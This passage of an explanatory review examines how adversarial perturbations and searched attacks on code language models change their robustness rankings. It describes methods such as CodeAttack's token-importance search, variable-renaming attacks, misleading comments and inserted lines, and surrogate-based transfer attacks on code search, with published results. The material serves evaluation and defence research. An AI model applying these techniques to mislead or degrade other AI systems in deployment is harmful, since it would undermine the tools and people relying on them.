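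They also tested whether each type of perturbation affected accuracy, found very small effects, and concluded that different perturbations act as interchangeable noise. If that held for code, the choice of attack would hardly matter. But the published tests have no separate term for the model, so a perturbation that helps one model and hurts another, as the labels did with Codestral and deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5, could average out to almost nothing.

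For code models, the claim implies that a separate robustness ranking adds little on tasks the models have mastered, and that reversals there should be small. The 13-model experiment supports this for attacked accuracy, but clean accuracy doesn't predict the ranking by accuracy drop. The coefficients for that ranking are 0.17 for capitals, 0.05 for labels and 0.02 for verbose instructions, although noise among the nine steady models partly explains these low values.

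Four of the models had clean accuracies between 76.2% and 76.9%. Under verbose instructions, three of them changed by at most 2.4 points, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct lost 21.7 points. A score of 76% is short of mastery, so this case may not contradict the claim, and failure to extract Qwen's programs might explain some of the loss. But buyers most need help distinguishing models with nearly equal clean scores, and here clean accuracy did not predict the difference.

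## Why does the same change hurt one model more than another?

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct lost far more accuracy under verbose instructions than other models with nearly the same accuracy on unmodified prompts, so general ability can't explain the gap. Researchers have proposed several other causes, which call for different fixes. Switching to another prompt layout can help a model that does badly with a certain layout, but it probably won't help one that relies more on a comment than on the code beneath it.

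Researchers have tested some causes by changing one thing, keeping the rest fixed and measuring the result. Other causes have a plausible mechanism but little evidence to support them.

### Prompt format

A language model learns from text in particular layouts, and training it to follow instructions usually adds another. A working program may be the most probable continuation of a prompt in a familiar layout, but not of the same prompt in an unfamiliar one. Developers train on different text, so their models need not all do best with the same layout.

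In 2023, Sclar and colleagues tried ten equivalent formats on each of 53 tasks and found a median gap of 7.5 points between the best and worst formats. On several tasks the gap exceeded 70 points. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples and instruction training. A format's performance on one model correlated only weakly with its performance on another, so they suggested that formats may not be good or bad in themselves.

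Errors in extracting answers from written replies can't explain this result, because the main score doesn't use those replies. It takes whichever valid answer the model gives the highest probability. Scoring the written replies instead produced larger gaps. The format therefore affected which answer the model favoured, and probably also whether it gave a valid answer.

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested four OpenAI models from 2023 on tasks that included programming. It presented the same content in plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON. These are the best and worst scores on HumanEval.

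| Model | Best format | Worst format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | JSON, 59.8% | plain text, 40.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-16k | JSON, 57.9% | plain text, 37.2% |
| GPT-4-32k | plain text, 76.2% | JSON, 22.0% |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | Markdown, 86.6% | plain text, 82.9% |

GPT-4-32k beats GPT-3.5-turbo by 36 points with plain text but trails it by almost 38 with JSON. This reversal is much larger than most in the robustness studies, and it required no misspelled words.

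The two GPT-3.5 models are closely related, and they have the same best and worst formats. He and colleagues measured the overlap between two models by listing each model's best formats, including any that worked about equally well, and dividing the number of formats on both lists by the number on at least one. The GPT-3.5 pair scored above 0.7, while models from different series often scored below 0.2. With only four formats, a score below 0.2 on a single benchmark means that the two models have no best format in common.

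The experiment shows that the format caused the differences, but not how. GPT-4-32k can evidently read JSON, because it scored highest with JSON prompts on HumanEval-X, where the task was to translate programs. Perhaps JSON prompts on HumanEval led it to wrap its programs in JSON too, and the testing software couldn't run them. The score of the newest of the four models, listed last in the table, varied by only 3.7 points, which could be chance.

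Newer models can still change rank when the instructions are reworded. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for 26 code models, uses three wordings of each instruction. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked as high as third and as low as 18th depending on the wording. The paper gives this example while discussing code review and vulnerability detection. In the overall results for code review, only 1.3 points separate third place from 18th, so a fall of 15 places can reflect a very small difference in score.

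### Spelling and tokens

Before a model receives text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed list. A common kind of tokeniser starts from single characters and joins neighbouring pieces using rules learned from the most frequent pairs in a large body of text.

For example, an invented tokeniser has six merge rules, applied in this order: s+h, e+d, a+r, sh+ar, shar+ed and E+D. It has only one rule for capitals because they are rarer in its training text.

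| Spelling | Tokens |
|---|---|
| shared | `shared` |
| shraed | `sh` `r` `a` `ed` |
| SHARED | `S` `H` `A` `R` `ED` |

The model has seen the first token in many sentences, but in the other two cases it has to piece the same meaning together from fragments, which it may rarely have done in training. Each model family has its own list of tokens. If the training text contained many database queries, whose keywords programmers often write in capitals, more capitalised words will be single tokens. The same typo can therefore split a word into two familiar tokens for one model and five fragments for another.

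That mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (Liu, Song et al., 2026) notes that replacing letters disrupts token boundaries, and it measures the damage from seven perturbations. Random capitals inside words, as in `iNpUt`, should split them into many fragments. Yet when the models wrote code directly, capitals changed their scores the least (by 9.7% on average), and synonyms, which are ordinary words, changed them the most (16.3%). The comparison isn't decisive because the perturbations may have altered different numbers of words.

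Two controlled comparisons suggest that tokens are at most part of the cause. *Smaller = Weaker?* compared models with their quantized copies, which use the same tokeniser and so receive identical tokens. When random capitals appeared in MBPP prompts, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B lost almost 1.8 times as many points as its quantized copy. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* tested StarCoderBase-1B before and after further training on clean prompts, which doesn't normally alter the tokeniser. The model solved 2.3% of HumanEval prompts with character-level changes before this training and 14.3% after it.

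A direct test of tokenisation's effect would keep the spelling fixed and vary where it is split into tokens. Without such a test, tokenisation remains a plausible explanation for why typos are hard for models, but a weaker explanation for why they hurt some models more than others.

### Memorised exercises

HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021, so a newer model's training data may include the exercises and their solutions, which researchers call contamination. A contaminated model can answer some prompts with memorised solutions, and rewording those prompts might prevent this.

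Suppose a model has memorised a share $m$ of the tasks. It can solve any task by ability alone with probability $s$, and after a rewording it still recalls a memorised answer with probability $r$. If it falls back on ability whenever recall fails, and the rewording does no other harm, then

$$\text{drop}=m(1-r)(1-s).$$

With $m=0.3$, $s=0.6$ and $r=0.5$, accuracy falls from 72% to 66%. An equally able model that has memorised nothing scores 60% before and after the attack. The contaminated model looks less robust, even though it still solves more benchmark tasks after the attack and the two would do equally well on new problems.

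Under the formula, the drop is also zero if the model still recognises the rewritten exercise ($r=1$), so a small drop doesn't prove that the model never trained on it. The three rewrites in the 13-model experiment keep the original test, which might be enough to trigger recall. Verbose instructions also leave the request unchanged, so memorised wording is unlikely to explain Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct's loss.

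Researchers could detect the effect of contamination by perturbing two sets of similar problems, one published before a model's training and one after. If the model is contaminated, its score should drop more on the older set. *TREAT* doesn't make that comparison. Gao and colleagues took many of their problems from public coding sites and acknowledge contamination as an unsolved limitation. Contamination could explain some of the score drops behind the rankings discussed so far, but this hypothesis has not been properly tested.

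### Names and comments

Programmers choose names and write comments to help readers, and in most training text the names and comments match the code. A model can therefore often be right by assuming that a function named `sort_list` sorts a list, but this shortcut fails when the names or comments don't match what the code does.

The robustness test in *TREAT* produces such disagreements. The model sees a short program and an input and has to predict the output, so it reads code but doesn't write any. Gao and colleagues changed the programs in four ways. One change combines new variable names, rewritten conditions and useless extra code. The other three add false claims about the program in comments, in print statements or as a plausible but wrong hint. The correct output stays the same in all four cases.

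The table gives accuracy on the original programs and its relative change after each alteration, for seven of the 16 models. The first four reasoned at length before answering, and the last three answered directly.

| Model | Original | Code rewritten | False comments | False print commands | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.5% | +0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| o4-mini | 99.0% | −0.5% | −13.6% | −1.5% | −6.8% |
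| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.7% | −8.6% | −2.5% | −7.1% | −7.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 97.6% | −2.5% | −27.6% | −10.8% | −8.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.6% | −7.9% | −7.9% | −7.3% | −3.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.8% | −12.8% | −30.5% | −27.4% | −20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 61.5% | −12.5% | −39.8% | −32.8% | −20.3% |

False comments lowered accuracy by 16.0% on average across all 16 models, slightly less than the 16.5% for false print commands. The 16.0% is the average of the individual results in the paper's table, but the paper's text gives 20.0% and calls it the largest drop of the four.

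Whether Claude Sonnet 4 or Qwen3-235B-A22B does better depends on the alteration. After the rewriting, Qwen gets about 95% right and Claude 87%. With false comments, Claude gets 92% and Qwen 71%. The published percentages all fit a set of 208 programs, and at that size both gaps between the models are too large to be chance. This is the best example in any of these experiments of two attacks exposing different weaknesses. Qwen follows rewritten logic well but is misled by false comments. Claude shows the opposite pattern, but the difference is much smaller.

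The seven models that reasoned first lost 4.6% on average over the four alterations, and the nine that answered directly lost 21.5%. Reasoning may explain the gap, since a model that works through a program line by line can rely less on the comments, but the two groups contain different models, and the reasoning group was far more accurate before the alterations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 6.7% answering directly, about as much as Claude Sonnet 4 lost with reasoning (6.5%). Testing the same model with and without reasoning would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of having a better model.

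The experiment shows that false comments mislead models that can otherwise work out the answer, but it is less certain how this applies to code generation. When a model has to extend a program, a comment is often part of the specification, and the programmer may want the model to follow it. False comments and verbose instructions both add English text around the task, but a model hurt by one is not necessarily hurt much by the other. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lost the most of all 16 models to false comments and also lost performance under verbose instructions, whereas GPT-4.1 lost 30.5% to false comments and hardly anything to verbose instructions.

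### Reasoning before the answer

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This could help with a damaged prompt, because the model restates the task in its own words and can then write code from the clean version. It could also hurt, because a longer answer gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and a mistake in the plan carries over into the program.

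Liu and colleagues tested this with 210 tasks from MHPP (Mostly Hard Python Problems) and 298 from BigCodeBench, a set of longer and more realistic tasks. Models either wrote code directly or first wrote pseudocode, an informal outline of the program. On the original MHPP prompts, writing pseudocode first lowered pass@1 from 17.1% to 8.1% for CodeLlama-13B and from 55.2% to 49.0% for GPT-5 mini, but raised it from 26.2% to 27.6% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did worse with pseudocode on MHPP but better on BigCodeBench.

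The robustness comparison includes only the DeepSeek and Qwen models. The table shows the average size of the relative change in score, whether the score rose or fell.

| Change to the task description | Code at once | Pseudocode first |
|---|---|---|
| Random capitals | 9.7% | 12.7% |
| Swapped letters | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| Replaced letters | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| Synonyms added | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| Synonyms substituted | 16.3% | about 8% |
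| Word endings changed | 10.1% | 22.1% |
| Translation and back | 10.3% | 6.4% |

(The paper prints the second figure for substituted synonyms as 8028, but the rank beside it implies a value of about 8.)

Averaged over the seven changes, the figure is about 13% for both ways of answering, but the order of the changes is quite different. Spearman's coefficient between the two columns is −0.18, so knowing which changes harm these models most when they write code immediately barely helps predict which harm them most when they plan first. Liu and colleagues suggest that changed word endings disturb the grammar that a chain of reasoning depends on, but their experiment doesn't test that explanation.

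Some of the pattern may be noise. When DeepSeek-Coder wrote code directly, it solved about 22 of the BigCodeBench tasks (7.4%) at its first attempt, so gaining or losing two tasks is a 9% relative change in its score. Because the measure ignores the direction of the change, these chance changes add up instead of cancelling out.

One of their examples also shows that a changed line of reasoning need not be a worse one. The task was to schedule jobs, each with a start time and a duration. With the original prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B planned to sort all the jobs by duration and ignored the start times. After random capitals appeared in the description, it planned to simulate the passing of time, which suits the task better. (The code that followed, as printed, never removes a finished job from the list, so it would probably have failed anyway.)

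These results don't contradict *TREAT*, because GPT-5 and the other models in its reasoning group were trained to reason, whereas the small models here only followed an instruction to write an outline. The small models' results show that an outline alone gives no general protection.

### Training on altered prompts

A model trained on many misspelled requests with correct solutions should learn to ignore the misspellings, so it should lose less accuracy under a typo attack than a model that saw fewer of them. Outside researchers can't check this for most commercial models, but they can train copies of an open model on different data and compare them.

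The fine-tuning study that included StarCoderBase-1B tested six models. Before further training, their average pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 26.1% on the original prompts to 6.2% on altered ones, an average relative drop of 78.2%. Training on altered prompts reduced the drop to 8.2%, but ordinary training on unaltered instructions and solutions alone achieved more than nine-tenths of that reduction.

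The 78.2% loss calls for some caution. Chen and colleagues put natural variations into prompts for open models of a similar age and found average losses of around 5%. The attacks differ, but the gap is large enough that the altered prompts may also have had a layout that untrained models couldn't handle. If so, ordinary training fixed a format problem rather than a problem with typos.

*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* also reports how far StarCoderBase-1B's protection against one kind of change carried over to another. Each row below shows a separately trained copy of the model. The figures are pass@1, with the relative drop in brackets.

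| Further training on | Original prompts | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered prompts | 21.3% | 14.3% (33%) | 18.4% (14%) | 18.9% (11%) |
| Character changes | 17.9% | 15.6% (13%) | 15.2% (15%) | 16.6% (7%) |
| Word changes | 17.1% | 14.5% (15%) | 16.5% (4%) | 16.8% (2%) |
| Sentence changes | 20.7% | 15.2% (27%) | 17.6% (15%) | 20.0% (3%) |
| A mixture | 20.2% | 16.6% (18%) | 18.5% (8%) | 19.2% (5%) |

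Training on word changes reduces the relative drop for every kind of change, while training on character or sentence changes doesn't reduce it for word changes. But as with rewritten sentences, the copy trained on word changes solves fewer word-altered prompts than the copy trained without any. The copy trained on the mixture does best on character changes and about as well as any copy on word changes, but scores one point lower on the original prompts.

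Training on any one kind of character change seems to help with the other kinds, but there is little sign that it gives extra protection against the kind used in training. On prompts with altered capitals, the copy trained on altered capitals had a relative drop of 16.8%. Copies trained on typos or swapped letters did slightly better, with drops of 13.5% and 12.4%, while the copy trained on unaltered prompts had a drop of 30.5%.

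These are true experiments because only the training data differed. But they are small, and the carry-over results come from a single model with one billion parameters.

### Lower numerical precision

Quantization rounds a model's parameters, which slightly shifts the probability of every possible next token. When two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which one the model picks, and that choice may affect the rest of the program. This mechanism gives no reason to expect either the original or the rounded copy to do better.

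Fang and colleagues' results look much like that. The percentages correspond to 126 comparisons. The quantized copy won 65, the original won 54, and seven were ties. Tossing a fair coin for the 119 decided comparisons would give a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. The comparisons also aren't independent, because MBPP and MBPP Plus share many tasks. The data don't support a general claim that quantization makes models more robust.

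Fang and colleagues show that the attack can decide which of two nearly identical models holds up better. On MBPP, the quantized copy of DeepSeek-Coder-33B lost less than the original under random capitals, but more under synonyms and under translation into German and back. They also see a tendency for models of one to three billion parameters to gain from quantization and for those above seven billion to lose, with exceptions in both groups. Many of the results are fragile because each score is the original's drop divided by the copy's. On the 164 tasks of HumanEval, a score of 5 could mean that the original lost five tasks and the copy lost one.

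A second experiment added random noise to the parameters themselves, and the quantized models usually held up better. This is only weak evidence about how the models handle changed prompts. The comparison may also be unfair, because the experiment added noise only to parameters that further training could adjust, and rounding may have excluded many of the quantized model's parameters.

### Which weaknesses would a new prompt remove?

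Much depends on whether the harmful text is in the user's task or in the template around it, which the model's operator controls. GPT-4-32k's collapse with JSON disappears when the operator sends plain text instead, so it doesn't predict how the model will do in a product that never uses JSON. The template also determines whether a model writes code at once or plans first, and for the two small models this choice changed which perturbations did the most harm.

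A template can also reduce some of a model's sensitivity to changes in the task description, which the template doesn't control. Liu and colleagues added a warning that the description might contain typos, synonyms or paraphrases, and scores became more stable with both ways of answering. The warning also raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's pass@1 on unaltered MHPP prompts from 26.2% to 32.4% when the model wrote code at once. Since those prompts hadn't been altered, the gain suggests that the extra instructions did more than help the model handle typos.

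Reliance on comments is more likely to be a lasting weakness. The comments come with the user's code, and deleting them would also remove the accurate ones. If a team's code is full of outdated comments, the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B-A22B could matter under any template, although nobody has shown that the difference carries over from predicting outputs to writing programs. Poor tolerance of odd spelling probably also lasts, at least until the developer retrains the model, but running a spelling checker on the input first might hide much of it.

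If contamination has let a model memorise an exercise, rewording that exercise removes an advantage the model would not have on new work. The resulting drop is more evidence that the model's clean score was inflated than that the model lacks robustness. Quantization changes a copy of a model for as long as that copy exists, but knowing that a copy is quantized does not tell us whether an attack will hurt it more or less than the original. Results for the original model may not hold for the compressed version that a company runs.

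Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct scores lower under verbose instructions, but removing the extra text restores its score. The loss can therefore be attributed to the template, though the mechanism is not yet known.

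## How does the search behind an attack favour some models?

Every model in the 13-model experiment received the same rewritten text. An attack that uses search instead keeps the changes that hurt the performance of the target model, or of a stand-in for it, so a model's rank depends partly on how well the search worked against that model.

### How a searched attack works

An early example is CodeAttack, which Jha and Reddy (2023) used on models that translated programs between languages, repaired faulty Java or summarised code in English. The attack alters the model's input program in four steps.

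1. Hide one token at a time and measure how far the model's scores for its original output fall. Tokens that matter most go to the front of the queue.
2. Ask CodeBERT, a small model trained on code, for 50 candidates to replace the token at the front.
3. Discard candidates of the wrong kind, such as a keyword in place of a variable name, and try the others on the target.
4. Stop once the output has become worse by a set amount. If that doesn't happen, move on to the next token, up to a limit of 40% of the program's tokens.

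The influence of token $i$ in the first step is

$$I_i=\sum_t o_t-\sum_t o'_t,$$

where $o_t$ are the model's scores for its original output and $o'_t$ are the scores with the token hidden. An attacker can't compute this for a service that returns only finished text. Closed models may therefore face a cruder search than open ones and look more robust for that reason alone.

Jha and Reddy compared CodeAttack with TextFooler and BERT-Attack, two attacks designed for ordinary text. These are the attack success rates for summarising PHP code.

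| Target | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 61.1% | 56.5% | 88.3% |
| RoBERTa | 62.6% | 60.5% | 87.5% |
| CodeT5 | 64.6% | 78.4% | 82.8% |

Of the three models, CodeBERT is the most robust under the two older attacks and the least robust under CodeAttack, which reverses the whole ranking. CodeAttack also uses CodeBERT to generate its replacements, which might have made CodeBERT more vulnerable to the attack. But the attacks differ in other ways too, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

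Some of the successes are also dubious. Three annotators checked samples of CodeAttack's altered programs and judged the syntax correct in only 60% of the Java samples, 70% of the C# samples and 76% of the Python samples. On the repair task, CodeAttack succeeded on more than 99% of programs for every model, so the success rates barely differ between models. The targets were also very small by current standards (CodeBERT has about 125 million parameters), so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

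### Five attacks on three models

In *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison on models of the same generation. They trained CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART for three tasks, none of which involves writing programs: deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection), deciding whether code contains a vulnerability, and summarising code.

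Four of the five attacks rename variables and functions. MHM and WIR-Random try random names, ACCENT tries names close to the original in a numerical representation of meaning, and ALERT tries names that a model predicts from the surrounding code. The fifth, StyleTransfer, changes the program's structure, for example by turning a for-loop into a while-loop. The table gives attack success rates in percent, so a lower number means a more robust model.

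| Task and model | MHM | WIR-Random | ACCENT | ALERT | StyleTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, CodeBERT | 47.1 | 35.0 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 0.4 |
| Clones, CodeGPT | 43.9 | 35.4 | 23.6 | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| Clones, PLBART | 45.9 | 30.2 | 51.6 | 9.1 | 0.7 |
| Vulnerabilities, CodeBERT | 57.1 | 18.2 | 31.1 | 4.2 | 22.0 |
| Vulnerabilities, CodeGPT | 29.7 | 13.1 | 25.0 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| Vulnerabilities, PLBART | 25.1 | 22.2 | 35.1 | 17.3 | 25.6 |
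| Summaries, CodeBERT | 93.8 | 79.8 | 64.9 | 48.6 | 30.0 |
| Summaries, CodeGPT | 87.1 | 52.9 | 21.2 | 23.5 | 6.7 |
| Summaries, PLBART | 90.8 | 62.0 | 53.7 | 54.4 | 14.5 |

In clone detection and vulnerability detection, each of the three models ranks first under at least one attack. CodeGPT always ranks first in summarisation, though the order of the other two varies.

Some of these gaps are trivial. The largest reversal is in vulnerability detection, where MHM fools CodeBERT more than twice as often as PLBART, but ALERT fools PLBART four times as often as CodeBERT. Du and colleagues had about 4,000 test programs for each task, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than two or three percentage points. Differences in accuracy before the attack can't explain the reversal either, because all three models started between 97% and 100%.

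Attacks that used random names did surprisingly well. MHM succeeded 57.8% of the time on average and WIR-Random 38.8%, compared with 20.3% for ALERT, which uses more plausible names. Du and colleagues suggest that random names produce code unlike anything in the training data. The resulting code was less natural, however, since MHM and WIR-Random changed the largest share of names and produced the code least similar to the original.

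Whether that disqualifies them depends on the threat. A reviewer would probably notice a variable called `IXSfZ`, but such names are very common in the input to a model used on deliberately obfuscated code.

A limit on the size of an attack's changes can also favour a model. The successful attacks on CodeGPT needed more editing than those on the other two models, with an average edit distance of 127, compared with 113 for CodeBERT and 110 for PLBART. A stricter limit would probably have blocked more of the attacks on CodeGPT and widened its lead.

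### Does the search matter, or the list of names?

The five attacks differ in the changes they consider and in how they choose among them. Wen, Hu and colleagues separated these two factors in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (2025). They gave seven search methods the same way of generating candidate names and used them to attack CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on four classification tasks.

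Within each task, the three models ranked in the same order under all seven methods, even when the attack tried random strings without guidance. But the gaps between them varied a lot. In vulnerability detection, CodeBERT beat GraphCodeBERT by 3.4 points under greedy search, which takes the most damaging replacement at each step, and by 34.8 points under a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates a population of altered programs.

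This suggests that the reversals Du and colleagues found come more from the kinds of change each attack allows than from the search method. The evidence is indirect because the two studies shared only one model and used partly different tasks.

The list of names affects how strong an attack is. When Wen and colleagues replaced plausible names with random strings, the success rate of CodeAttack's search fell from 60.0% to 17.1% on the task of identifying a program's author. CodeAttack rejects changes that move the program too far from the original, which may be why it did so poorly with random strings. The genetic algorithm has no such filter, and its success rate was similar with random strings (63.6%) and plausible names (68.3%). Random names therefore don't always make an attack stronger, and they are easy to spot. Three developers marked at least 97% of the programs with random names as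 abnormal, but no more than 10% of those with names chosen for their similarity to the original.

### The number of queries

A query is one trial of an altered input on the target. Suppose model E has a serious weakness on half of its tasks, where one candidate change in five makes it fail, and no weakness on the rest. Model F has a slight weakness everywhere, and one change in 50 makes it fail. If an attack tries $n$ random candidates per task, its expected success rates are

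$$\text{E: } 0.5\,(1-0.8^n) \qquad \text{F: } 1-0.98^n.$$

With five queries, the attack succeeds on 34% of E's tasks and 10% of F's. With 100 queries, it succeeds on 50% of E's and 87% of F's. The ranking reverses even though the models, tasks and candidate changes are the same.

The five attacks in Du and colleagues' study averaged very different numbers of queries per program: 160 for ACCENT, 213 for WIR-Random, 446 for StyleTransfer, 1,614 for MHM and 1,946 for ALERT. Du and colleagues conclude that higher success generally takes more queries, but ALERT used the most and came fourth in success. Across the five averages, the Spearman correlation between queries and success is −0.1.

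More queries also give a model that samples its answers more chances to fail by bad luck. If the model solves a task nine times in ten regardless of the wording, a search that stops at the first failure will appear to succeed within 20 queries 88% of the time. The same error can affect Paul and colleagues' distance measure, because a chance failure on a nearby variant makes the safe distance look shorter than it is.

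### Misleading lines after the task

Hossen and Hei (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code*, tested code-generating models by adding up to three misleading lines after each task description. In one version, they picked these lines at random from a handwritten list, which includes harmless code, such as `flag = 0`, and a comment recommending a "two pointers approach". In the other, called DegradePrompter, they told GPT-4 Turbo to write new lines for each task, including unused variables and misleading comments.

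In DegradePrompter, GPT-4 Turbo writes the lines to suit each task, but it does so in one pass, without seeing how any model responds. All the models receive the same lines, so this is a stronger fixed attack rather than a search. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval, with the relative drop in brackets.

| Model | Clean | Handwritten lines | DegradePrompter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.5% (1.3%) | 90.2% (2.7%) |
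| Claude 3 Sonnet | 82.3% | 82.9% (−0.7%) | 62.6% (23.9%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74.8% | 65.4% (12.6%) | 56.2% (24.9%) |
| Phind (34B) | 73.4% | 70.2% (4.4%) | 60.7% (17.3%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct (6.7B) | 72.6% | 70.6% (2.8%) | 61.2% (15.7%) |
| WizardCoder (15B) | 55.3% | 37.6% (32.0%) | 36.3% (34.4%) |
| CodeLlama-Instruct (7B) | 40.1% | 29.8% (25.7%) | 29.9% (25.4%) |
| OctoCoder (15B) | 38.0% | 17.8% (53.2%) | 25.8% (32.1%) |

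Ranked by relative drop, Claude 3 Sonnet falls from first place with the handwritten lines to fourth with DegradePrompter, as does Gemini 1.5 Flash on MBPP. Ranked by accuracy under attack, the eight models keep the same order on HumanEval, although Claude's lead over the small DeepSeek model shrinks from 12.3 points to 1.4. On MBPP, two pairs of adjacent models swap places.

DegradePrompter isn't stronger against every model. OctoCoder's score fell 20 points with the handwritten lines but only 12 with those from GPT-4 Turbo. Someone who tested only OctoCoder would have concluded that the handwritten lines were the stronger attack.

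GPT-4o was the most robust model under DegradePrompter on both benchmarks, and it comes from the same developer as the model that wrote the misleading lines. It was also the best model before the attack, so its robustness may have nothing to do with the shared developer. Repeating the test with lines written by a Claude or Gemini model would help show whether the shared developer matters.

### Attacks that carry over between models

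An attacker who can't see a model's scores can search on a surrogate model and use the result against the real target. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works for code search, which is a retrieval task rather than a generation task. A model turns a query and a collection of code snippets into lists of numbers, and the system returns the snippets whose numbers are most similar to the query's. The attack renames variables and functions in an irrelevant snippet so that it looks like a good match.

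Wang and colleagues ran the search on two surrogates, CodeT5+ with 110 million parameters and OASIS with 1.5 billion. Changes that raised the similarity score on the surrogate also raised it on another model in at least 95% of cases. The table shows the average rise on a scale where 100 is a perfect match, and a smaller rise means a more robust model.

| Model under attack | Python, CodeT5+ as surrogate | Python, OASIS as surrogate | C++, CodeT5+ as surrogate | C++, OASIS as surrogate |
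|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic-embed-code | 39.3 | 28.4 | 24.7 | 15.8 |
| CodeT5+ | 38.9 | 23.2 | 26.6 | 12.8 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 27.1 | 19.0 | 14.0 | 8.8 |
| OASIS | 18.2 | 13.7 | 13.1 | 9.2 |

On Python, the models rank in the same order with either surrogate. On C++, each surrogate ranks one place lower under the attack developed on it than under the other attack. CodeT5+ does worse than Nomic-embed-code only when CodeT5+ is the surrogate, and OASIS does worse than Voyage-code-3 only when OASIS is. The gaps are small, but one would expect this bias if an attack exploits weaknesses peculiar to the model it was developed on. Tokenisers may contribute, since CodeT5+ uses a different one from the other three models, whose tokenisers are nearly the same.

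The models' similarity scores also cover different ranges, so it is risky to compare models by how much their scores rise. But a model's range on the same snippets doesn't depend on the surrogate, so differences in range can't explain why the models' order changes when the surrogate does.

The high transfer rate counts any rise in similarity as a success. In Wen and colleagues' classification tasks, the altered program had to make a second model give a wrong answer, and on average only 24% to 33% of successful attacks transferred. Code generation is closer to these classification tasks, because a changed prompt has to make the model write a program that fails its tests.

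The retrieval study also includes two recent general models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Each had to pick from a set of candidates the function that matched a description. Wang and colleagues had altered two of the candidates using CodeT5+. Accuracy fell by 14 to 22 points for GPT-5.4-mini and by 15 to 20 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, depending on the programming language. The two models' drops never differed by more than three points, so the attack hardly distinguishes their robustness.

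To keep its changes inconspicuous, the attack had to choose new names in the style of the old ones, with at least as many underscores or capital letters. This rule affected these two models differently from the retrieval models. Dropping it made almost no difference to the retrieval models, but it weakened the attack on GPT-5.4-mini, whose accuracy on Python rose from 81% to 93%, probably because the unrestricted names looked like nonsense.

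### When an attack fails

If an attack fails, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor. Wang and colleagues adapted CodeAttack to code search and ran it directly against Voyage-code-3, where it raised the similarity score by an average of 5.2 points after about 10,800 queries per snippet. The changes they had found on CodeT5+ raised the score by 28.0 points, with one query per snippet. A researcher who tried only CodeAttack could easily have concluded that Voyage-code-3 was robust.

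Researchers have encountered this problem with image classifiers. Many attacks follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine newly published defences and found that seven had made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the underlying weakness. Attacks tailored to those seven defences broke six completely and one partially.

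In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) got a similar result by running the same four attacks on more than 50 published models, without tailoring the attacks to each model. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 points. Because the drop was much larger for some models than for others, a ranking based on the published figures could also have been wrong.

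Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in code search. After they trained CodeT5+ on a mixture of ordinary and altered examples, their original attack raised similarity by only 4.0 points, down from 39.9. When they ran the attack's search again on the retrained model, similarity rose by 34.7 points. The training had protected the model mainly against the changes found by the first search.

Hossen and Hei's defence has not yet been tested against an attack designed to defeat it. They added a warning that the task might contain misleading code, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on HumanEval recovered from 56.2% to 73.8%, which put it ahead of Claude 3 Sonnet at 72.0%. But GPT-4 Turbo had written the misleading lines without access to the warning. Lines designed to get around it might lower scores further and change the order again.

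An attack on an image classifier usually has to keep every pixel close to its original value, so a picture of a cat still shows a cat. Any success is then a real mistake, and a stronger attack gives a better estimate of the worst case. Programming tasks have no equally reliable limit. A lower score under a stronger search is not always more accurate, because the search may succeed by finding a wording that changes the task or, like CodeAttack, by breaking the program it alters.

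Searching is also harder with text than with images. Pixel values can change gradually, but there is nothing halfway between two variable names, so a gradient only roughly indicates which replacement will do the most harm, and the search can easily miss that replacement.

The image defences were also claimed to withstand deliberate attackers, whereas many tests of code models concern ordinary variation. The failure of a weak attack is poor evidence of security. But a company that wants to know how often its programmers' typos lead to faulty code can find out by testing typical typos, even if a determined search could make the same model fail on almost every task.

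## Can a test without external attacks give one fair ranking?

If every attack favours some models, one alternative is to have each model produce its own variations of a task. Fang and colleagues propose a test that does this, called EvaLooop, after their comparison of 13 models. A model writes a program, describes it in English, writes a new program from that description, and repeats the cycle until its code fails. They call the resulting score unified and unbiased because nobody chooses an attack, such as adding typos or changing the code's layout.

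### The loop

EvaLooop starts from the 378 tasks of MBPP Plus and handles each one as follows.

1. The model writes a program from the request.
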